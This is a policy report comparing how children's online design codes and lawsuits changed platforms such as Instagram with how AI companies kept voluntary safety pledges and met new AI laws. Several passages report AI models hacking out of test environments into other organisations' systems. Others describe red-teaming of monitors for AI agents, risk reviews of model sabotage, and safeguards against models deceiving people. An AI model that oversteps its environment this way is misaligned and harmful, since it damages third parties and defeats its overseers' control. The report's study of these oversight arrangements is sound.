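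Companies also announced smaller measures without legal prompting. Tubefilter's *YouTube, TikTok, Meta address scrutiny with resources for teens* (2025) describes how platforms use Safer Internet Day each February to publicise their work for children. In 2024 YouTube announced a way for parents to supervise their children's accounts. A year later it commissioned videos on mental health, and TikTok added a guide to safety and privacy. In Wood's categories, the first measure is an end-user tool and the other two are information, so none of them is a new default.

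### Instagram's Teen Accounts

The largest change without a specific American rule behind it was Teen Accounts, which Instagram launched in September 2024. It automatically limits who can contact users under 18 and what they see. Instagram made accounts private for all under-16s, including those who already had public ones, and for 16- and 17-year-olds who joined from then on. Its 2021 private-account default had not changed existing public accounts and had covered 16- and 17-year-olds only in certain countries. Under-16s now need a parent's permission to loosen the Teen Accounts settings.

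Meta extended the scheme to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025 and aligned its content filter with PG-13 film ratings that October, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

Meta announced that it would move teenagers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to Teen Accounts within 60 days, so the United States did not get them before Britain. Because Meta was designing one product for several legal systems, the rollout is poor evidence of what American pressure alone can achieve.

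Meta said it launched Teen Accounts to give teenagers automatic protections and parents more control, a reason it repeated in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). But a large group of states had sued the company over harm to children in 2023, and New Mexico had filed its own case that December. Ireland had also fined it in 2022 for making children's accounts public. Meta may have launched Teen Accounts partly to strengthen its position in court, although the timing can't prove this. Until the courts became involved, it could also have withdrawn the protections for American teenagers at any time.

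### The New Mexico case

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, in a case about misleading the public on the safety of its platforms. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury. On 6 August he found that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with something the public shares. Public nuisance claims more often involve pollution, and the judge compared the platforms to a factory whose emissions were psychological harm and sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund, most of it for treatment.

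He also ordered design changes for users under 18. Meta must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and stop most notifications overnight and during school hours. It must cap use at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. It may not recommend a minor's account to an adult with no connection to the child. PPC Land quotes an internal Meta test from June 2019 in which teenagers made up 26% of the people its systems recommended to "groomers".

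As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, some of the orders match changes Meta had already made. The clearest case is Teen Accounts, which the judge required Meta to keep for five years, with private accounts by default. This requirement adds no new protection for New Mexico's teenagers, but it bars Meta from dropping Teen Accounts during that time.

The judge refused to restrict recommendation feeds, infinite scroll or autoplay, although he accepted that they encourage compulsive use. He thought an order on ranking would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and that restricting Meta alone could damage it because its competitors use the same features. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes his conclusion that such industry-wide features "require legislative or executive branch action". The European Commission had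 made a preliminary finding against the same features in July, under the Digital Services Act.

Federal privacy law also limited the order. The judge concluded that under COPPA he could not make Meta request children's personal data or track them passively, even to check their ages. But he told Meta to ask for proof of age from accounts it suspects belong to children under 13. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that it is unclear what that proof could be.

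The order covers only New Mexico, where Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 between 2018 and 2024. It sets no overall deadline for introducing the changes. Meta said it would appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

### Verdicts and settlements elsewhere

On 25 March, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn the award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July. The verdict compensates one person and requires neither company to change anything, though thousands of similar claims are pending. In May, Google, TikTok, Snap and finally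 Meta settled the first federal case brought by a school district, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Youth Online Safety*.

The states had filed the largest case in 2023. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Finding | Sum | Design changes required |
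|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, state court, jury | 24 March | Unfair practices | $375 million | None |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and others, Los Angeles, jury | 25 March | Negligent design by Meta and YouTube | $6 million | None |
| New Mexico v. Meta, state court, judge | 6 August | Public nuisance | $567 million | Yes, in New Mexico |
| State attorneys general v. Meta, federal court, Oakland | Settled 26 August | None; Meta admitted no wrongdoing | $12.1 billion, rising to $17.1 billion on conditions | Yes, in participating states |

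Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate agreement with Texas. New Mexico and Florida are also missing from the list of participating states in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement, which the judge had approved by 27 August, sets defaults for users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram. These users have a combined limit of two hours a day and cannot use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Direct messages are exempt. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. Most of the terms last 10 years.

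Meta also agreed to keep its private defaults for teenagers. The agreement made a company policy enforceable across most of the country, as a design code would have done.

The recommendation feed again changed little. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised, and a parent can make it compulsory, but the personalised feed remains the default. Infinite scroll also remains. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, said the deal relies too much on parents and leaves the default algorithms alone (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Her criticism is fair for the feed but weaker for the time limit and the night block, which apply unless a parent acts.

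An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations do not bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential. Confidentiality would be a loss, since publishing a table of platforms' settings was one of the ICO's most effective measures. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which lets the states act on the kind of failures that the feature audit found.

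Under the deal, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The rivals can take on these obligations through a settlement, a law that binds them, or verified voluntary compliance. About $5 billion of Meta's payment also depends on what its rivals do, including whether they make comparable payments.

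Meta said that some measures, such as blocking the filters, made sense whatever other platforms did, but that the overnight block works better if every platform has one, according to the Free Speech Center. Meta had an obvious interest in having competitors face the same restrictions, but its argument is plausible, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. This also helps explain why voluntary measures rarely limit the time children spend on a platform. A company that sets such limits alone may lose users to its competitors, whereas making accounts private does it less harm.

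According to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says Meta's settlement omits protections his state won at trial. The settlement's daily limit is lower than New Mexico's, but a parent can remove it.

According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the states used a settlement to get around the Constitution. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule on hiding like counts, and the settlement imposes a similar one. Meta's agreement to the terms matters legally, but the objection has some force, because companies facing billions of dollars in claims may accept rules that a legislature could not have passed, and no court then tests those rules fully.

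### California's law on addictive feeds

The rule on like counts came from California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which is separate from the state's design code. The act also bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on data about them unless a parent agrees.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit mostly rejected NetChoice's attempt to block California's law on personalised feeds. The judges thought that whether a personalised feed counts as a company's own speech depends on how that feed works, and NetChoice had not shown enough about its members' feeds. They blocked the law's like-count rule because California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. Johnson writes that the court "upheld" the law, but this was another ruling on a preliminary injunction, not a final decision.

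The law goes further on feeds than the Meta settlement because children get a feed without profiling unless a parent chooses otherwise. The UK code's profiling standard is similar, but the ICO has made little progress in getting platforms to follow it.

### Design codes in four other states

Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina and Vermont have also passed design codes.

| State | Takes effect | NetChoice lawsuit |
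|---|---|---|
| Maryland | October 2024 | Filed February 2025 |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | None by March 2026 |
| South Carolina | February 2026 | Filed by March 2026 |
| Vermont | January 2027 | Filed November 2026 |

*NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that when NetChoice sued, it listed California, Texas, Arkansas, Utah and Louisiana as states where courts had blocked or halted similar laws. The list omits Maryland and South Carolina, so courts had probably not blocked those two codes, since NetChoice would have wanted to mention such rulings. There also appears to have been no public enforcement case under any of the four codes. They can't yet explain any change in a platform's design, except perhaps one made in anticipation.

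The drafters had California's defeats to learn from. Johnson draws four lessons from the Ninth Circuit's rulings:

- Define the services covered by their audience or design features, and not by their content.
- Give companies and users a choice of age-estimation methods that protect privacy.
- Keep age checks that trigger protections separate from those that restrict access to content.
- Define terms such as "best interests of children", or avoid them.

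Maryland kept the phrase "best interests" but defined it by particular harms, such as foreseeable physical or financial injury and severe psychological harm. Marmor thinks the phrase is still open to challenge after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. But the definition gives Maryland a stronger defense than California had, and Maryland's federal courts are in a different circuit, where the ruling is persuasive but not binding.

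Vermont's code covers a service if minors make up at least 2% of its audience, which a company can often check without judging the service's content. Johnson says Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina all used tighter language than California. The tighter language should help defend the laws against claims that they are vague, but it also tends to narrow what they forbid.

Vermont's code, which imposes a duty of care over design and data use and requires "proportionate" age assurance, still faces several objections. NetChoice argues that nobody can tell which age assurance methods are good enough, and that companies will collect sensitive data from every user to be safe. It also argues that the code stops websites from using information about a minor to tailor their services, which could prevent them from finding and removing underage accounts. The attorney general's rules were meant to clarify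 the requirements, but NetChoice says the final version, published in October 2026, did not. Another trade association, the CCIA (2026), was commenting on revised rules in November and asking for more time.

The privacy group EPIC argues in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* that courts have repeatedly rejected much of NetChoice's case. But California's age rule fared well in court partly because it let companies protect everyone instead of estimating ages, and Vermont's may be harder to defend if it doesn't give companies that choice.

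### Whether American children got the same defaults

| Protection | British teenagers | American teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: private accounts, ages 13–15 | January 2021 | January 2021 |
| Instagram: new accounts private, under 16 | July 2021 | July 2021 |
| YouTube: private uploads, ages 13–17 | August 2021 | August 2021 |
| Instagram: new accounts private, ages 16–17 | By mid-2022 | Autumn 2024 |
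| Instagram: parent's permission to loosen settings, under 16 | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2024 |
| Facebook and Instagram: two-hour limit and night block, under 18 | Not part of the US settlement | Required by the August 2026 settlement in participating states |

The matching dates for younger teenagers cannot show whether the UK code or more general pressure led the platforms to change worldwide, so the United States is not a clean comparison.

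The delay for older teenagers is more informative. Instagram made accounts private by default for British 17-year-olds when British and European data law protected them and American law did not. American 17-year-olds got the same default when Meta adopted a common standard, while it was defending lawsuits in the United States. An American who was 16 in the summer of 2022 was an adult, or nearly one, by the time Teen Accounts arrived.

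The 2026 limits came from lawsuits over past harm, which the states settled almost three years after filing. Legislators can set a rule before harm occurs and apply it to every company. Judge Biedscheid thought a court could not fairly impose such a rule on Meta alone. But the American cases secured time limits, which the UK code never required, and an auditor with access to the company's internal workings. Meta has promised these protections only in the participating states and territories, so British teenagers will get them only if Meta chooses to extend them or a British regulator asks for them.

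## What AI companies did under voluntary safety pledges

By the end of 2024, AI companies had published evidence that they were keeping about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies made more pledges at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but by late 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had not published the safety framework they promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened their own frameworks, both with less careful competitors in mind. Six companies signed a new accord with the White House in September 2026, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December.

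### The 2023 commitments to the White House

The Biden administration obtained the first commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models do dangerous things, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward people who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-made images and sound, publish their models' abilities and limits, research the risks to society, and use AI on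 problems such as climate change and cancer.

The administration meant the commitments as a stopgap. It announced them alongside plans for an executive order and legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

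The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so it did not cover a company's next model if that model was less powerful than GPT-4. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included a way to check what companies did. The European Commission's 2009 principles for social networks were also voluntary, but the Commission made companies declare what they were doing and sent testers to check their claims.

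### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team of four from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) and settled the rest with their co-authors.

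The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Part of the commitments | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
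|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses of the model | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Red-team the model for every type of risk in the commitment | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
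| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The items that nearly every company could show it had met took little effort or helped sales. For example, describing what a model can do also advertises it. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium on AI safety, but the researchers found no clear evidence that members shared information on risks there.

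Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, the highest figure for any of the eight commitments. But half of them made no image or audio models and got those points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The second lowest was 34%, for offering rewards for reporting flaws. That is surprising, because a company that offers rewards has good reason to publicise them.

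Vague wording made some scores almost meaningless. The companies had promised, among other things, to work on "protecting children", but the commitments didn't define what that required, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for partnering with two child protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though its encrypted messaging hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. By contrast, the UK Children's Code specifies which settings must be off by default.

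### Published evidence and actual conduct

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The 17% for security therefore probably underestimates what companies did.

The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues tested nothing themselves. Many safety claims by social networks failed when the EU's testers checked them in 2009 and when American researchers did so in 2026. Nobody has run a similar check across the 2023 AI commitments, so it is not clear which error is larger.

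The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the highest scores partly reflect which companies agreed to sign first.

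They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The first half resembles the self-declarations the EU required in 2009. The second half would have helped with the UK code too, because few companies said what they would have done without it.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This went much further than anything in the 2023 commitments.

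Each company was to publish a framework setting this out. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

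Publishing a framework is about the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to keep and to check, yet 40% of signatories still had not published one at least nine months after the deadline. The 12 companies that did publish include most of the best-known American developers, so their frameworks cover much more of the industry's leading models than one would expect from the number of companies.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a company decides in advance what precautions it will take if a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, a company might test whether its model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon. If it can, the company must block such requests and protect the model against theft before releasing it. After adding the safeguards, the company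 assesses the remaining risk.

The frameworks differ in what they cover and how they measure it. Amazon's sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and the automation of AI research. Microsoft's sorts models into four risk levels and requires further review and safeguards for the top two. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that Nvidia and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a company's judgement, but a company can pick a benchmark that misses the danger.

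Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All six researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management in AI. They gave low scores, which they accept may be natural for such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the frameworks are too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it did what it promised.

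The EU principles had the same weakness, since a network that promised little could easily keep its word.

### How companies revised their own pledges

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. A new clause allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions, which OpenAI itself judges, include first confirming that the risks have really changed and announcing any adjustment publicly.

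Anthropic made a bigger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and defined a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

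Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has two lists of safeguards. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of misuse. Its recommendation for the industry would probably also require security good enough to stop well-resourced groups from stealing the model, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND.

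Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the revision:

- The thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
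- One company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".
- If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

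The argument about competitors has some merit. Meta made a similar argument about its overnight block for teenagers, which works better if every platform has one. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise in advance, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a risky system.

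The difficulty of measuring risk is a weaker reason for dropping a pledge to pause. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could have continued doing so and kept the pledge, though the burden would have grown with each model.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it published its reasons. It has also made some commitments to follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Similarly, the time limits in Meta's settlement with American states tighten if rivals accept equivalent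 ones. But the settlement binds Meta, while Anthropic can rewrite its policy and published four further versions between February and July 2026.

The policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these filters with other safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but readers can check the dates.

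The filters belonged to a level that Anthropic had defined in detail and could afford to meet. It had left the higher levels, where a pause was most likely, largely undefined. Companies also responded more readily to specific requirements in the children's codes, especially those that didn't threaten their business.

### Access for outside evaluators

Some AI companies have let outsiders examine systems that the public cannot see. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on pilot risk assessments and given it access to models. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. Wang and colleagues found no equivalent at the other 14 companies.

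In March 2026, the evaluator METR reported that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. That month METR also published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR later reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research.

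This is better evidence than companies' own statements. Social media companies have been less open. When the ICO invited two platforms to voluntary audits of their recommendation systems, both declined. The AI companies may have been more willing because METR cannot fine them, whereas the ICO can. They also have more to gain from a favourable outside opinion, since they warn about the dangers of their own products.

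Voluntary access is weak because the company decides whom to admit and what they may see, and an evaluator who is too critical may worry about losing access. METR also uses the access it gets from companies for its own research. In its revised policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by promising review by experts who have no major conflicts of interest and who see material with little or no redaction. But the promise covers only certain circumstances, and in February Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require such a review, although it was already running pilots.

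### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored well on the 2023 commitments, are not among the accord's signatories.

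*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether models hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

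The accord creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

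The provision on hacking followed a series of failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. All three companies had pledged in 2023 to red-team their models, and all three were among the six highest scorers for published practices. Evidently, companies with high scores could still have serious failures. However, the public knows about these incidents largely because the companies disclosed them.

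Basu notes that on the day the accord was signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns some months before the company's models hacked into other organisations' systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team, would not have solved that problem, because the team can only warn. The fourth layer, a board committee, might solve it if the committee hears from the team directly and is willing to overrule the executives.

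The accord set no deadlines at first. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed a timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House statement names Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI.

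It is too early to say whether the companies will meet these deadlines, and meeting them would prove fairly little. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on 30 December, whatever the auditor later found.

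Much of the accord's effect will depend on terms that nobody has announced. The auditor in Meta's settlement over teenagers' accounts can see internal data and documents, but descriptions of the accord mention no similar access for its auditors. Those auditors would report to each company's board, and there is no mention of publishing their findings. If the reports stay private, outsiders will have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did.

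An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to another voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews the most advanced models, but the administration did not publish the text. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, researchers cannot score companies on this framework as they did on the 2023 commitments.

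## The first binding AI rules compared with the children's codes

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's duties for AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. No regulator appears to have fined a company under any of the three, so the longer record of the children's codes is some of the best evidence on what these laws may achieve, though it is a good guide to only some of their features.

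### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts most of its duties on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

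Companies must also review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report risks. Companies must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the California Legislature allowed them to do this confidentially.

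SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for AI models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* calls it "a very light-touch approach". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the lighter approach on the grounds that AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, while late rules may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

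New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has become much closer to California's SB 53 since the legislature first passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted SB 53's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

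The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

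| Law | Penalties possible from | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No public penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information |

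The maximum penalties differ widely for a large company. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that broke SB 53 three times would owe California at most $3 million, or 0.03% of its revenue, while the EU could fine it $300 million for breaching the AI Act. California's children's design code is far harsher than SB 53 because its penalties apply to each affected child.

### A code that companies can choose to sign

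The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice that resembles the UK Children's Code. Each code explains how to meet a binding law and carries no fine of its own. Developers need not sign the EU code, just as online services may depart from the ICO's standards if they can show that they meet data protection law in another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but must show in another way that it meets them.

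The UK code has a stronger legal position because it covers every relevant service, whether or not the service signs it, and courts must take it into account. It also deals mostly with settings that a child can see, while the EU code's safety chapter deals mostly with procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers steps from identifying and analysing risks to deciding whether to accept them.

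The European Commission has begun gently. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice, much as the ICO preferred letters and meetings. But its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission gained its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews was describing incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

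### The allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of a breach of SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, a level at which its safety framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

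OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that the company had no definitive test of such independence. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous.

The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which holds companies to promises they write themselves. Vague wording gives a company a defence, and its next framework may be vaguer. Researchers had already criticised the voluntary frameworks as too vague to check.

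The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and place it in one of three tiers for each. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6's preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but those don't cover loss of control.

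OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that the older framework remained the foundation of its safety work. It could have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be only a partial defense, because SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The missing tiers are stronger evidence than the February dispute because anyone can check the published reports for them. The Attorney General would still have to decide whether leaving them out broke the law.

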